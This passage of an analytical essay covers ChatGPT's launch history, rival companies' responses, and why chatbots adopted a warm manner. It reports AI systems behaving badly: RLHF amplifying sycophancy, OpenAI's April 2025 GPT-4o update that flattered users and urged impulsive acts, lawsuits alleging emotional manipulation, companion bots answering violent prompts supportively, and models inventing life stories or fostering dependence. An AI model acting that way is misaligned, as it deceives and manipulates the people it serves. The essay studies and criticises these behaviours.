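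OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. It told staff not to call this a product launch, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that one aim was to fix flaws using public feedback. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says on the podcast BG2Pod that the company planned to close the demo after a month.

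In a poll on OpenAI's internal messaging system, most employees guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. It had a million within five days. Mayne remembers Sam Altman, the chief executive, telling everyone at the staff party a few weeks after the launch that the excitement would die down. In January, Altman said he would have expected about a tenth as much.

These low expectations fit David's account of path dependence, in which people act without much thought for the long run. Altman is a partial exception, because he expected people to end up talking to computers, though he did not expect the ChatGPT demonstration to begin that change. On launch day he predicted that systems like ChatGPT would become important in everyday computing, and he wrote that language interfaces were "probably the next best thing" until computers could connect directly to the brain.

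### Where the accounts disagree

Kahn says work on ChatGPT began in early 2022. Turley said in 2025 that he didn't think the project had begun even weeks before the launch, and Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside ChatGPT* advertises his story of a "10-day sprint". Kahn and Turley may be talking about different things, since training a model to hold a conversation takes much longer than building a website around it. OpenAI's announcement supports the longer timeline because it describes collecting dialogues and repeating the training several times.

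How accidental ChatGPT looks depends on how long OpenAI had been working on it. If the whole project took ten days, a minor scheduling conflict could have prevented it. If OpenAI had been training conversational models for most of a year, it would probably have released one eventually, even without that launch.

Accounts of the motive differ too. The Verge gives Schulman the deciding vote and says that both he and Altman wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly. Briefly stresses that Altman hoped to beat a competitor. Kahn notes that OpenAI was raising money at the time, though the company calls the timing a coincidence. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). If so, his colleagues could honestly remember different reasons for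 the same decision.

The trial also covered OpenAI's failure to tell its board about the launch. Helen Toner, a director at the time, had said in a 2024 podcast that the board learned of it from social media, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated this in her testimony. Another director, Shivon Zilis, said the whole board had expressed "extreme concern". Their evidence could mean that management thought the preview too minor to mention, or that it habitually withheld information from the board, as Toner believed.

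Witnesses at a trial speak under oath, but lawyers choose questions that suit their side's case. Robertson and colleagues noticed that Zilis's answers often differed slightly from her deposition. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict doesn't establish why the company released ChatGPT.

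The founders' doubts have probably become more dramatic with retelling, because doubts make a better story when the product succeeds. If ChatGPT had failed, few people would have asked about Sutskever's ten questions. The staff poll is more reliable than anyone's memory of being surprised, because employees wrote down their guesses before they knew the result. The statements Google's leaders made to their staff in December 2022 are useful for the same reason.

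### Google and Microsoft respond

About two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google employees asked at a meeting whether the company had missed its chance. Pichai and Dean answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* (2022). Google was already using LaMDA's technology in search, for example to recognise when somebody might need personal help. Dean said language models had so far worked mostly "under the covers" in Google's products, and he wanted them to become more prominent.

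Google was therefore already pursuing the most promising alternative to the chatbot, building AI into software people already had. It had been testing search pages with AI-written answers since early 2022. But on 6 February 2023, less than two months after the meeting, it announced a chatbot called Bard. It said there was so much excitement that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

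The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations because some users had received disturbing replies. Bard and Claude became available to the public in March.

Google could have kept its models inside search and Assistant, and its leaders had seriously considered doing so. By early 2023, this would no longer have prevented the chatbot from becoming popular, because ChatGPT already had tens of millions of users. But it could have left the public with two familiar forms of AI instead of one. Google's choice is the clearest case of ChatGPT changing the form of a rival's product as well as its release date.

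Rivals seem to have copied smaller choices as well. According to Turley, quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI settled on $20 a month for a ChatGPT subscription after he posted a short questionnaire on the messaging service Discord. Many other companies then charged the same, though nothing in the technology requires that price. This is only modest evidence, since new companies often match the market leader, but it supports the idea that developers were following OpenAI's example as well as responding to what users wanted.

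### If OpenAI had waited six months

A six-month delay would have moved ChatGPT's release to the end of May 2023. Other developers already had systems of their own.

| Developer | What it had in November 2022 | Likely next step without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Chatbots that play characters, open to the public | More growth, mostly as entertainment |
| Google | LaMDA in limited demonstrations, AI answers in test versions of search | AI answers in search or a cautious chatbot, in 2023 or later |
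| DeepMind | Sparrow, a research chatbot | A limited trial, if anything |
| Anthropic | Claude, for internal research | More waiting, until a rival moved |
| Meta | BlenderBot 3, and Galactica just withdrawn | Probably nothing large for some months |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's models, through a partnership | AI features in its existing software |

OpenAI might not have needed the full six months. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, so waiting for that model would have delayed its chatbot by less than four months. The better model might have made a bigger impression.

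Google's plans are harder to reconstruct. Pichai said in October 2025 that in a different world Google would "probably have launched our chatbot maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too*. He has a reason to suggest that Google was close to launching. Google did release Bard within a few months of ChatGPT, but it lowered its release standards because of ChatGPT. Pichai's remarks to employees in December 2022 suggest a slower schedule, perhaps with a limited launch at the company's conference in May 2023.

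According to *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024), Amodei has compared withholding Claude to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. If this describes AI companies in 2022, each stood to gain by releasing a chatbot whether or not its rivals did, and one of them would soon have released one.

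Google and Anthropic held back their chatbots while other companies did, and released them after OpenAI released its own. Their behavior was closer to an assurance game, in which each player is content to wait as long as everyone else does, than to the prisoner's dilemma in Amodei's comparison. Restraint can last much longer in an assurance game, so OpenAI's decision to go first mattered more than that comparison suggests.

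But the wait would have ended as soon as one company released a good general-purpose chatbot. Suppose that four developers other than OpenAI could each have done so, and that each had a 20% chance of doing it in any six months. If their decisions were independent, the chance that none of them released one would be 41% after six months, 17% after a year and 3% after two. The real chances are unknown, and the decisions weren't independent, because one scandal could have deterred all four, so a long wait was more likely than this calculation implies. Still, a popular general-purpose chatbot would most probably have arrived in 2023 even if OpenAI had waited, and by the end of 2024 even if OpenAI had never released one.

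Schulman thinks a small team could have built something as good as GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019 if it had known everything that researchers learned later, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. But nobody had that knowledge then, so this wasn't an option at the time.

A delay could have had a much larger effect on which company led the field. OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a loss of about $545 million. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more. It might have done so without ChatGPT, since it had already invested $3 billion. But if Anthropic or Google had released the first popular chatbot, that company would have had the famous name and the early users. Those users were valuable for their feedback as well as their subscriptions, since Chen says that user feedback has become one of the main ways OpenAI improves its models.

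The form of the product would have changed least, because OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic had all built conversational systems before ChatGPT's release. By November 2022, a six-month delay at one of them was very unlikely to produce a different design. These similar systems don't show that the design was inevitable earlier, because the groups were so closely linked.

### If OpenAI had released a writing tool

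Releasing a specialised tool would have been a bigger departure. If OpenAI had launched a writing assistant in November 2022, with a document on the screen and buttons for drafting, shortening and rewriting, it would have competed with Jasper and similar products that already ran on OpenAI's models. It probably would not have gained a million users in five days. Google would have had no emergency and could have kept adding AI to search and email. Microsoft was already building OpenAI's models into its software, including a design program and a tool for making business applications.

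For a year or so, many people might have met language models mainly as features of programs they already used. Whether that would have lasted depends on what happened when somebody released a good, free chatbot. Users of the writing tool would have had a familiar alternative, and companies would have had a successful product other than a chatbot to copy, which could have left room for both designs. Turley said in 2024 that a chatbot was "not what we meant to build", so even the people in charge of ChatGPT didn't see conversation as the only possible product.

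But the uses that surprised Google varied widely, and a writing tool would have served only some of them. Chen attributes the demand for ChatGPT to its generality. People could bring it a broken program, a recipe or a medical question without first finding the right tool. OpenAI could have added such functions to its writing assistant one by one, but each addition would have made a single text box for any request more attractive. Jasper's difficulties after ChatGPT came out also suggest that a general tool was more attractive than a writing tool.

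## Whether chatbots needed an emotional manner

A chatbot can accept any request without replying like a friend. The first ChatGPT was reserved even though OpenAI had trained it on human feedback and given it a persona and a chat window, so those choices weren't enough to make a chatbot affectionate.

Little more than two years later, a warm tone was normal for chatbots. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) gave the same ten prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Character.AI and Replika. Some were neutral, such as a question about the weather, and others personal, such as a confession of loneliness. They found a warm, affirming tone across the six products. For example, Claude told the lonely user, "I'm here for you."

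Bhat and Long call chatbots' warmth a deliberate design strategy. Their audit is decent evidence that warmth had become common, but one researcher's notes on 60 exchanges can't show how that happened. Their claim that chatbots fake thoughtfulness by revealing an answer gradually, when the full text is ready almost at once, is also doubtful, because a language model produces text piece by piece and showing the pieces as they come saves people from waiting. A warm tone could likewise be partly a by-product of how developers build these systems.

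### How ratings turn into flattery

RLHF begins with people choosing between answers. Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer accepts the false premise and offers an explanation, and another points out that the wall isn't visible from there. Suppose 60% of raters pick the agreeable answer, perhaps because the correction sounds rude.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training on raters' preferences can increase sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. The reward model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores has to predict how often raters prefer one answer to the other. In the most common formula, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If raters prefer the agreeable answer by 60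 to 40, it scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41, points more.

Training then shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. In an idealised version, it multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* to the power of (strength × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The strength controls how far the model may move from where it started. The odds of an agreeable answer rise by a factor of 1.5 at a strength of 1, and by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, at a strength of 5.

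The figures below apply this formula to a model that starts by agreeing with the mistake in 20% of its answers.

| Strength of training | Agreement if raters favour it 60 to 40 | Agreement if raters favour correction 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 46% | 7% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

With enough training, RLHF turns raters' mild preference for flattery into a nearly fixed habit in the model, although nobody asked for it. If raters slightly prefer answers that don't flatter, the same training almost eliminates flattery. RLHF also has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a user's mistake to begin with.

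Training may not make a model more agreeable even when most raters prefer agreeable answers. When training is gentle, its direction depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeable answer, taken over all pairs of answers, so a strong dislike counts for more than a mild preference. Suppose the agreeable answer gets 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth because it contains dangerous advice. The average is then slightly below zero, and training makes the model less agreeable.

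Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a mistaken user or to replies that correct the mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 replies of each kind per question. Correction usually scored higher, but agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, choosing from a larger batch made agreement more likely on those questions and less likely on the rest.

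Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change that would stop training from increasing flattery. The developer subtracts points whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, which changes only the scores and not the conversation. In the example above, 0.41 points would be enough. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when people only hint at what they think. Shapira and colleagues prove the result but do not test it in training.

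The formula for flattery applies to any trait, so if raters slightly prefer reassuring answers, training will make the model more reassuring. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like answers that feel supportive or save the user from embarrassment. That is plausible, but the reserved ChatGPT of 2022 was also trained using people's ratings, so such training doesn't always produce a warm manner.

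Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may believe the mistake the answer agrees with. OpenAI's contractors ranked InstructGPT's answers to prompts that mostly came from other people, whereas ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the person ChatGPT has just agreed with or corrected.

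### Making the same model warmer or colder

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, deliberately trained five models to be warmer. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained the five models to imitate the rewrites. The models ranged from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o itself. Most of the extra warmth appeared within two passes through the data.

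The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with clear answers: 500 each on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 on disinformation. The originals got 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points in the paper's opening summary.

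The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is.

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style: direct, brief and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included this control for only two models.

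The results for the cold models are the most useful for deciding whether conversation needs warmth. These models could still hold a conversation, and on the whole they answered at least as accurately as before. A few thousand rewritten replies were enough to make the same model warmer or colder, so a developer can add or remove warmth with fairly little training. But the study didn't test whether people would want to use the cold models, and the two styles may have differed in more than warmth.

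The experiment also points to a second possible source of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models by imitation, without human ratings of the answers, and the warm models still became more sycophantic. One explanation is that people often write kind phrases when they are avoiding a disagreement, so a model that learns the phrases also learns the avoidance. If so, some flattery comes with warmth, but a conversational system doesn't have to be warm. The researchers think that training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, might produce warmth without flattery.

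### An update that flattered too much

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. The last reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

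The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery. The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This fits the conjecture about people who rate the answers to their own questions, though OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed.

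Before the release, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the checks the company used to approve a release tested for sycophancy. It considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts but released it because of the users' ratings, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

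This was an open decision, and the clearest case of a company changing its chatbot's manner by changing what it rewarded. But restoring the previous version returned users to a model many already found warm, so the episode was about how much warmth to have, and nobody was proposing a return to the reserve of 2022. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

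### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT the same day. Paying customers complained so much that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says GPT-4o came back only for paying subscribers and describes its style as complacent and people-pleasing.

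OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for bringing back GPT-4o. Some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to the new model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a tone, such as "Friendly", and adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

The truce didn't last. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, follows the campaign over the next year. In late September 2025, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was sending emotional or sensitive messages to a different model. OpenAI said this was a safety measure. Families had begun suing the company in August, and in November seven more lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

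OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Two weeks later, more than 30 people held a vigil outside its headquarters in San Francisco with several hundred paper cranes. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep the model, while a petition for OpenAI to release it for research had only 472 signatures. Developers could still use GPT-4o in their own software, but OpenAI will shut off the remaining standard text versions on 14 January 2027.

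The 0.1% figure is limited evidence that users were indifferent to a chatbot's warmth. According to the petition for a research release, ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5, so they had to select GPT-4o by hand, and free users couldn't select it at all. By then OpenAI had also made the newer models friendlier. Most people who stopped using GPT-4o moved from one warm chatbot to another, so their switch doesn't show that they wanted a cold one.

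量子位 describes an analysis of nearly 1,500 posts, which found that some protesters relied on GPT-4o for work and others treated it as a unique companion. The analysis takes its title from one user's plea not to kill the only model that still seemed human.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a critic's argument that GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it led them to campaign against its retirement. That may be true of some of them, but the same argument could dismiss almost any loyal customer. People's protests look the same whether they depend on a product that manipulates them or miss one that was good for them.

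### Few conversations, many people

Public debate is a poor guide to how people use chatbots, because emotional attachment to a chatbot gets more attention than a request to fix a spreadsheet. In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. But he worked mainly from posts in online forums, where people are more likely to describe an unusual relationship than a routine email.

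*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI researchers and the economist David Deming, used a program to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. Requests for practical guidance, information and help with writing together made up nearly 80% of use.

Anthropic reported similar results in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). It classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional, a category that included coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Both companies were studying their own products and had a reason to prefer a low number, but their categories were fairly broad and their results agree.

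Because ChatGPT has so many users, even small percentages can represent a lot of people. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so 1.9% would be roughly 340 million messages. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Even with only the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025, the 0.1% still choosing GPT-4o in January 2026 would be 500,000 people, about 20 times the number who signed the petition.

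Emotional use may also have been growing. OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a main focus of its safety work. So emotional use is unlikely to be why OpenAI built a general chatbot, although it could be a reason to keep the chatbot's manner warm.

Topic counts also don't measure how much users value a chatbot's tone, which affects every conversation. A person asking for help with a tax form may enjoy some encouragement, but the conversation would still count as practical guidance. The figures show that few people come to a general chatbot mainly for emotional reasons, but other users may still care about its manner.

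People who do come to chatbots for emotional reasons have separate products, which several governments have started to regulate. Replika, launched in 2017, lets each user design one companion and charges for features such as a romantic relationship. Character.AI offers a huge range of characters. Affective design is the main thing these products offer, as it was for XiaoIce in China.

An emotional manner can go badly wrong in companion chatbots. When Bhat and Long gave Character.AI and Replika prompts about violence, the chatbots sometimes replied with warmth and support. A general assistant can make the same mistake, but developers have more reason to make a companion take the user's side, because that is much of what its customers pay for.

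Companion apps have many users, but far fewer than general assistants. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, while ChatGPT had 800 million a week. Pi, a general chatbot from the start-up Inflection, is a closer test of whether warmth wins customers. Inflection launched it in May 2023 as a kind and supportive personal AI. By March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Pi had about six million monthly users. ChatGPT had started earlier and could do more, so Pi's manner may not have been what held it back. But Pi was warmer than ChatGPT when it came out, and that didn't make up for its disadvantages.

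### Cooler chatbots

DeepMind had a more emotionally reserved chatbot, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT came out. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes training Sparrow to follow 23 rules. Some prohibited obvious harms such as threats and insults, and others barred it from pretending to be human or building a relationship with the user.

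People rated Sparrow's answers, as in ordinary RLHF, but they also tried to trick it into breaking particular rules. DeepMind trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the rule violations, then used both to train Sparrow. After this training, people who tried to make Sparrow break a rule still succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind never turned Sparrow into a public product, so nobody knows how popular it would have been. But it had the same basic ingredients as ChatGPT, and its developers chose to train it away from emotional closeness.

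Newer models still need rules of this kind. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model invented a life story for itself in about 40% of its replies when the conversation invited it to share something personal. It claimed to have pets, a working-class childhood or a recent break-up. A single instruction stopped this. So a persona doesn't have to include a fictional biography, though a model may invent one unless told not to.

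Chen also separates warmth from encouraging dependence. After telling a lonely user that it is there for them, a chatbot can either suggest messaging their sister or say that nobody else understands. Both replies are equally warm, but only the second presents the chatbot as the user's sole support. AI judges easily distinguished the two replies in each of eight such pairs. Human raters agreed well on extreme examples but hardly at all on ordinary ones, so a company can forbid the worst replies more easily than it can police the subtle ones.

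Changing the instructions partway through a conversation may also fail to change a chatbot's manner. In another of Chen's tests, a model that had started a conversation by encouraging dependence kept doing so after Chen removed the instruction that caused it. The model treated the relationship as an established fact, much as it would treat the user's job. Chen ran this test on fairly small models, and found no clear evidence on whether the invented life stories make people more dependent.

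Company guidelines are now meant to keep chatbots warm without making users dependent on them. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, asks them to be "empathetic" and "engaging", as Ibrahim and colleagues note, but it also discourages sycophancy. In October 2025 OpenAI added that its models should respect people's ties to others and not encourage isolation. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it wanted Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users, but also wanted users to understand that an AI can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is.

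These documents are good evidence that both companies deliberately give their products some warmth, but weaker evidence of how the products behave. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a sycophantic model that broke its own guidelines.

Users can also turn the warmth down. The styles OpenAI offered with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 included "Professional" and "Efficient" as well as "Friendly". The same model can therefore serve people who want different manners, at little extra cost to the company. But most people leave software on its default settings, so the company still decides how warm the chatbot is for most users.

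### What users choose and what companies measure

There are two ways to explain why so many chatbots became warm. Users may prefer warmth, in which case almost any company that wanted customers would have eventually provided it. Or companies may have measured and rewarded things that favour warmth, such as quick thumbs-up ratings, in which case different measures would have produced a different manner.

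The August 2025 protest over the removal of GPT-4o is the best evidence that users prefer an emotional manner. Paying customers missed the model's manner, asked for it back and got it within a day. OpenAI then made its later models friendlier, despite its recent embarrassment over a chatbot that flattered users. A rival with a cold chatbot would have faced the same demand. However, the protesters had used GPT-4o for more than a year, and nobody knows how many would have asked for that manner if they had never encountered it.

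The April 2025 update supports the other explanation. People who tested it before release seemed to like it, but within days OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. A pleasant answer can get a thumbs-up immediately, while the harm from bad advice may appear weeks later, when nobody is collecting ratings. A friendly manner can also win unearned trust, as Maeda and Quan-Haase warn, and high ratings may partly reflect that trust.

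The number of companies with warm chatbots isn't enough to show that chatbots needed an emotional manner, because the companies didn't develop them independently. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which models from several developers were asked for a metaphor about time, and all gave one of the same two metaphors. They attribute such similarities partly to overlapping use of RLHF.

Market demand and company choices probably each explain part of the outcome. Many people like friendly answers, so a chatbot with some warmth was likely in any competitive market. But each company decides how much to weigh that immediate appeal against accuracy and the user's longer-term interests, and a company that sells coding agents has less reason to prioritize it. The intense, affirming manner of GPT-4o was therefore much less inevitable than ordinary friendliness.

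A fair experiment would randomly assign new users to a warm or a cool version of the same model for several months, then let them switch. If most of the cool group switched and most of the warm group stayed, user preference would be the better explanation. If most users in both groups kept the version they were given, habit would matter more than preference, and the default would matter a great deal.

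The record so far suggests that a cool default can be hard to keep. Sparrow met the first two conditions for an open decision, because DeepMind had built a cooler chatbot and clearly took the idea seriously. Releasing it probably would not have changed the usual manner of chatbots for long. When OpenAI released a model that many users found colder, it brought out a friendlier one only about three months later. But it kept a cooler style in the settings, so competition seems to have pushed the default towards warmth without removing the alternative.

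## How hard it now is to move away from chatbots

If chatbots are locked in, something since 2022 must have made conversation more attractive or other designs harder to adopt. The possible causes are the training data that conversations supply, developers' tools, assistant transcripts on the web, users' habits, and the memories chatbots store about users.

People can be tied to a company, to the chat format or to affective design. A person whose whole history is in ChatGPT has a reason to stay with OpenAI. Another might happily move to Claude but feel lost without a chat box. A third might accept any company and any interface but miss GPT-4o's tone. A feedback loop that creates one of these ties may have no effect on the others.

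### Conversations as training data

Every conversation gives a developer examples of what people ask for, and sometimes a rating of the answer. The developer can use both to train the next model, which attracts more users, who supply more conversations. A design with few users gets little data and improves more slowly.

Companies use this material, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings in 2025. But that doesn't show how large the effect is, and only a large effect could keep other designs out. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) argues that people have little motivation to use rating buttons, because a rating changes nothing they can see.

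Conversations also don't stay with one company. Researchers who ran a free ChatGPT site collected a million conversations, with users' consent, in a public dataset called WildChat. Another holds a million conversations with 25 models. Rivals can train on both, so the data helps the chat format more than it helps OpenAI.

Other designs produce feedback too. A programmer who accepts or ignores a suggested line of code gives clearer feedback than most chat users do. Models can also learn some skills without human feedback, for example by writing programs and checking whether they pass a test. The more developers rely on such checks, the less of an advantage it is to have an early lead in collecting conversations.

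### Formats for developers

Programmers who build on a language model usually send it a list of messages labelled "system" for the programmer's standing instructions, "user" for what the person wrote, and "assistant" for the model's replies. OpenAI popularized this format in 2023, and rivals copied it closely. Model developers also train their models on text in this format, so the models and the software around them now fit each other, which is a condition for lock-in in David's account.

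The chat format constrains programmers much more than it does the public. An accounting program can put an invoice in a "user" message and turn the reply into a completed form, so its customer never sees a conversation.

A common format also makes it easier to switch providers. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026), researchers sent the same history to a DeepSeek model that had recently processed it and to a Qwen model that hadn't. The Qwen request cost about 13 times as much as the DeepSeek one for a history of 10,000 tokens, or short pieces of text, and 26 times as much for 200,000. The gap arose because providers charge far less for text they have just processed. When neither had a stored copy, Qwen was 44–47% cheaper. A programmer who switches therefore pays the higher price once, after which the new provider has a copy too.

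### Assistants in the training text

The base models of 2020 needed a sample conversation in the prompt to respond like an assistant. Since then, people have posted many chatbot conversations online, so a new base model may learn to write like an assistant from ordinary web text, before anyone trains it to be a chatbot. This feedback could affect even a developer that has no users and doesn't want to copy ChatGPT.

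The evidence is circumstantial. A direct test would train two base models on the same text, except that one model's text would exclude chatbot transcripts, and count how often each model answers like an assistant when the prompt contains no sample conversation. Comparing old base models with new ones would be easier, but they differ in too many other ways.

Developers also have a reason to remove such transcripts, because models can get worse when trained on other models' output. Later training can easily change the voice, as it did for Ibrahim and colleagues' warm and cold models. Web transcripts may therefore influence the persona a developer starts with, but they don't force the developer to sell a chatbot.

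### Habits

Zhu and colleagues looked for users' habits in WildChat. They studied only the first message of each of about 140,000 conversations, which 7,955 users had between April 2023 and May 2024. An earlier project had separated the task in each message from the wording around it. In "Please write a Python program", for example, "please" is wording and the rest is the task. Software then converted each piece of text into a list of numbers so the researchers could measure how similar any two pieces were.

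Regular users kept bringing new tasks but soon stopped finding new ways to ask. Fitted curves give about 14 kinds of task after 20 conversations but only three or four kinds of wording, most of which appeared within the first five conversations. Different people settled on different wording and didn't become more alike with practice, which fits a path-dependent process with many possible end states.

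People also tended to keep using words from their early conversations. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. All 13 words and phrases tested followed this pattern, with early users' rates about 6 to 49 times those of everyone else. For an arbitrary letter, "b", the ratio was only about 2.

However, a polite person will say "please" both early and late, even if the early conversations have no influence on the later ones. Zhu and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving each person a separate baseline in their statistical model, and the link between early and late use remained strong. Early use of "please" may still only reflect how polite someone already was, and the researchers accept that their data can't establish cause.

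Users' wording habits also loosened when the model changed. After 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the same site, their wording changed about as much as a beginner's does between conversations. People who had varied their wording more at the start also kept using the site longer, which makes it less likely that narrow habits kept people there.

The study can't measure attachment to the chat format, because everyone in it used a chat box. People could also take their favourite phrases to any design that accepts typed instructions, including DirectGPT. A habit that forms in five conversations takes little time to build compared with a typist's hundred hours of retraining, although people may not notice that they have the habit.

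### Stored memories

A chatbot that knows a user's job, family and tastes can give better answers than one that starts from nothing. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that this makes the chatbot harder to leave, and that leaving becomes emotionally difficult when the memories are intimate. The argument is theoretical, but some users do behave this way. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several models, one man said "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds" and stayed with it for his hobbies because teaching another model about himself would take too much effort.

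Users may not know which memories they would leave behind if they stopped using a chatbot. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of the memories in the study without being explicitly told to. By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced the usual list of memories with a summary that hides individual entries by default. According to *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude store memories separately and have no shared way of organising them.

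Users can still move their memories. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) notes that existing products support import and export, and *MemShift* (2026) cites a Google page on importing from other AI platforms into Gemini. European law also gives people a right to data portability. It is less certain that the memories remain as useful after the move. In earlier research, some agents did worse with memories from a different model, while others did about as well.

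A chatbot's memory of its users mainly ties them to the company that runs it. Google connects Gemini's memory to its office software, so the same personal history could support a product with no chat window.

### What each feedback holds in place

| Feedback | Tie to one company | Tie to the chat format | Tie to affective design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations as training data | Some | Some | Some, if raters like warmth |
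| Developers' message formats | Makes leaving easier | Some, among programmers | None |
| Transcripts on the web | None | Little | Possible, through the persona |
| Users' habits | Little | Plausible but untested | Strong for a minority, as with GPT-4o |
| Stored memories | Strongest of the five | Little | Some, when the memories are intimate |

The path-dependence view depends most on something making it hard to move away from chatbots, and none of the five ties to the chat format clearly does that on its own. Several weak ties could still together have that effect, especially if companies keep copying each other.

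### When beliefs lock in

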